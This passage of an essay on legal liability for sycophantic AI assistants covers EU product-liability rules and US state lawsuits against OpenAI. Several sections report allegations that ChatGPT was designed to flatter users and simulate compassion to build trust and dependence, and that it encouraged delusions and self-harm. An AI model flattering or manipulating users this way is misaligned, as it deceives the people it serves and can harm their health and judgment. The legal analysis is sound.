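The Directive counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet, but its preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books. A developer might argue that a flattering reply is information, like bad advice in a book. The injured person could answer that the defect is the assistant's tendency to flatter, which is part of the software. Courts will have to decide which argument to accept.

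A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts judging this must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. These powers matter for claims about training because the ratings and their weights are usually secret.

Foreseeability still matters as a defence. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can't use this defence just because it never looked for the defect.

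Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised. The preamble describes damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. A user might qualify if an assistant made their psychosis worse. Nadia wouldn't, even if she could prove that the assistant had caused every change in her.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue under ordinary rules about fault, but it withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the problem of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

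### The American lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They say it encouraged violence, suicide and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice.

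Of the claims in eight U.S. states' lawsuit against OpenAI, those about ChatGPT's design are the most closely related to feedback training. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They present its sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT.

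OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, promised further safeguards, and said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. According to company figures reported by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

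An average like this can hide heavy use by a few. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day with ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average. The reply is also about safeguards and use, and doesn't settle whether OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to keep people talking.

The states claim that sycophancy was a designed feature. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI describes it as a second-order effect. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that outsiders lack. If those records showed that staff had wanted more flattery because it brought users back, the states' description would be right.

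The states may not need to prove intent. Legal research that Carroll and colleagues cite found that intent is hard to establish and that most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require proof of it, although courts still treat such proof as key evidence. Courts also often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but according to the same research, that test works badly for personalised products because every customer sees something different. ChatGPT users all have different conversations, and an agreeable reply that harmed one person might have been harmless to another.

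Florida's suit relies on more kinds of law. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability for a defective design and failure to warn, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, while strict liability, like the European rule, doesn't require carelessness. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, argues in a private suit that the harm to him was foreseeable. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls it "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices", rather than a glitch. All of these are allegations, and a complaint presents only one side.

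### Whether a slow change of style or taste is a legal harm

Most of the effects described in earlier sections fall outside these laws. The EU's ban on manipulation requires a distorted decision and significant harm. Nadia's emails became shorter over a year without her deciding at any particular moment to shorten them. The guidelines let authorities consider cumulative effects, duration and reversibility when judging whether a harm is significant, but someone still has to show that there is a harm. The Product Liability Directive requires an injury that doctors would recognise.

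American law may cover slightly more of this influence. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT causes "behavioral addiction and cognitive harm", and Bernard and Hendrix list harm to critical thinking among the October claims. If courts accepted that weaker thinking is an injury even in an otherwise healthy person, some gradual effects of assistants could count as injuries. The states would still need evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline, and the people who rely most on an assistant may have found thinking hard before they started using one.

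There are good reasons for the law to stay out of changes in taste. Novels, schools and friends change people's tastes too, and a court would have no neutral standard for deciding which version of a person was the right one. If any lasting influence counted as an injury, a developer could be liable for helping a shy user to speak up. But an effect too small for any individual to sue over can still matter when hundreds of millions of people share it. The loss of variety in writing is an example, because no single writer has lost much.

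Rules requiring evidence from providers would suit such effects better than compensation. Current liability rules give developers a strong reason to check whether their assistants make people ill, but little reason to check for changes in manner such as curtness. Li and colleagues want providers to state which people and settings their safety tests covered, and for how long. For assistants that offer regular personal advice or companionship, they want evidence about sustained use before release. A provider could meet these demands without proving that its product changes nobody, and courts would not have to decide whether short emails are worse than long ones.
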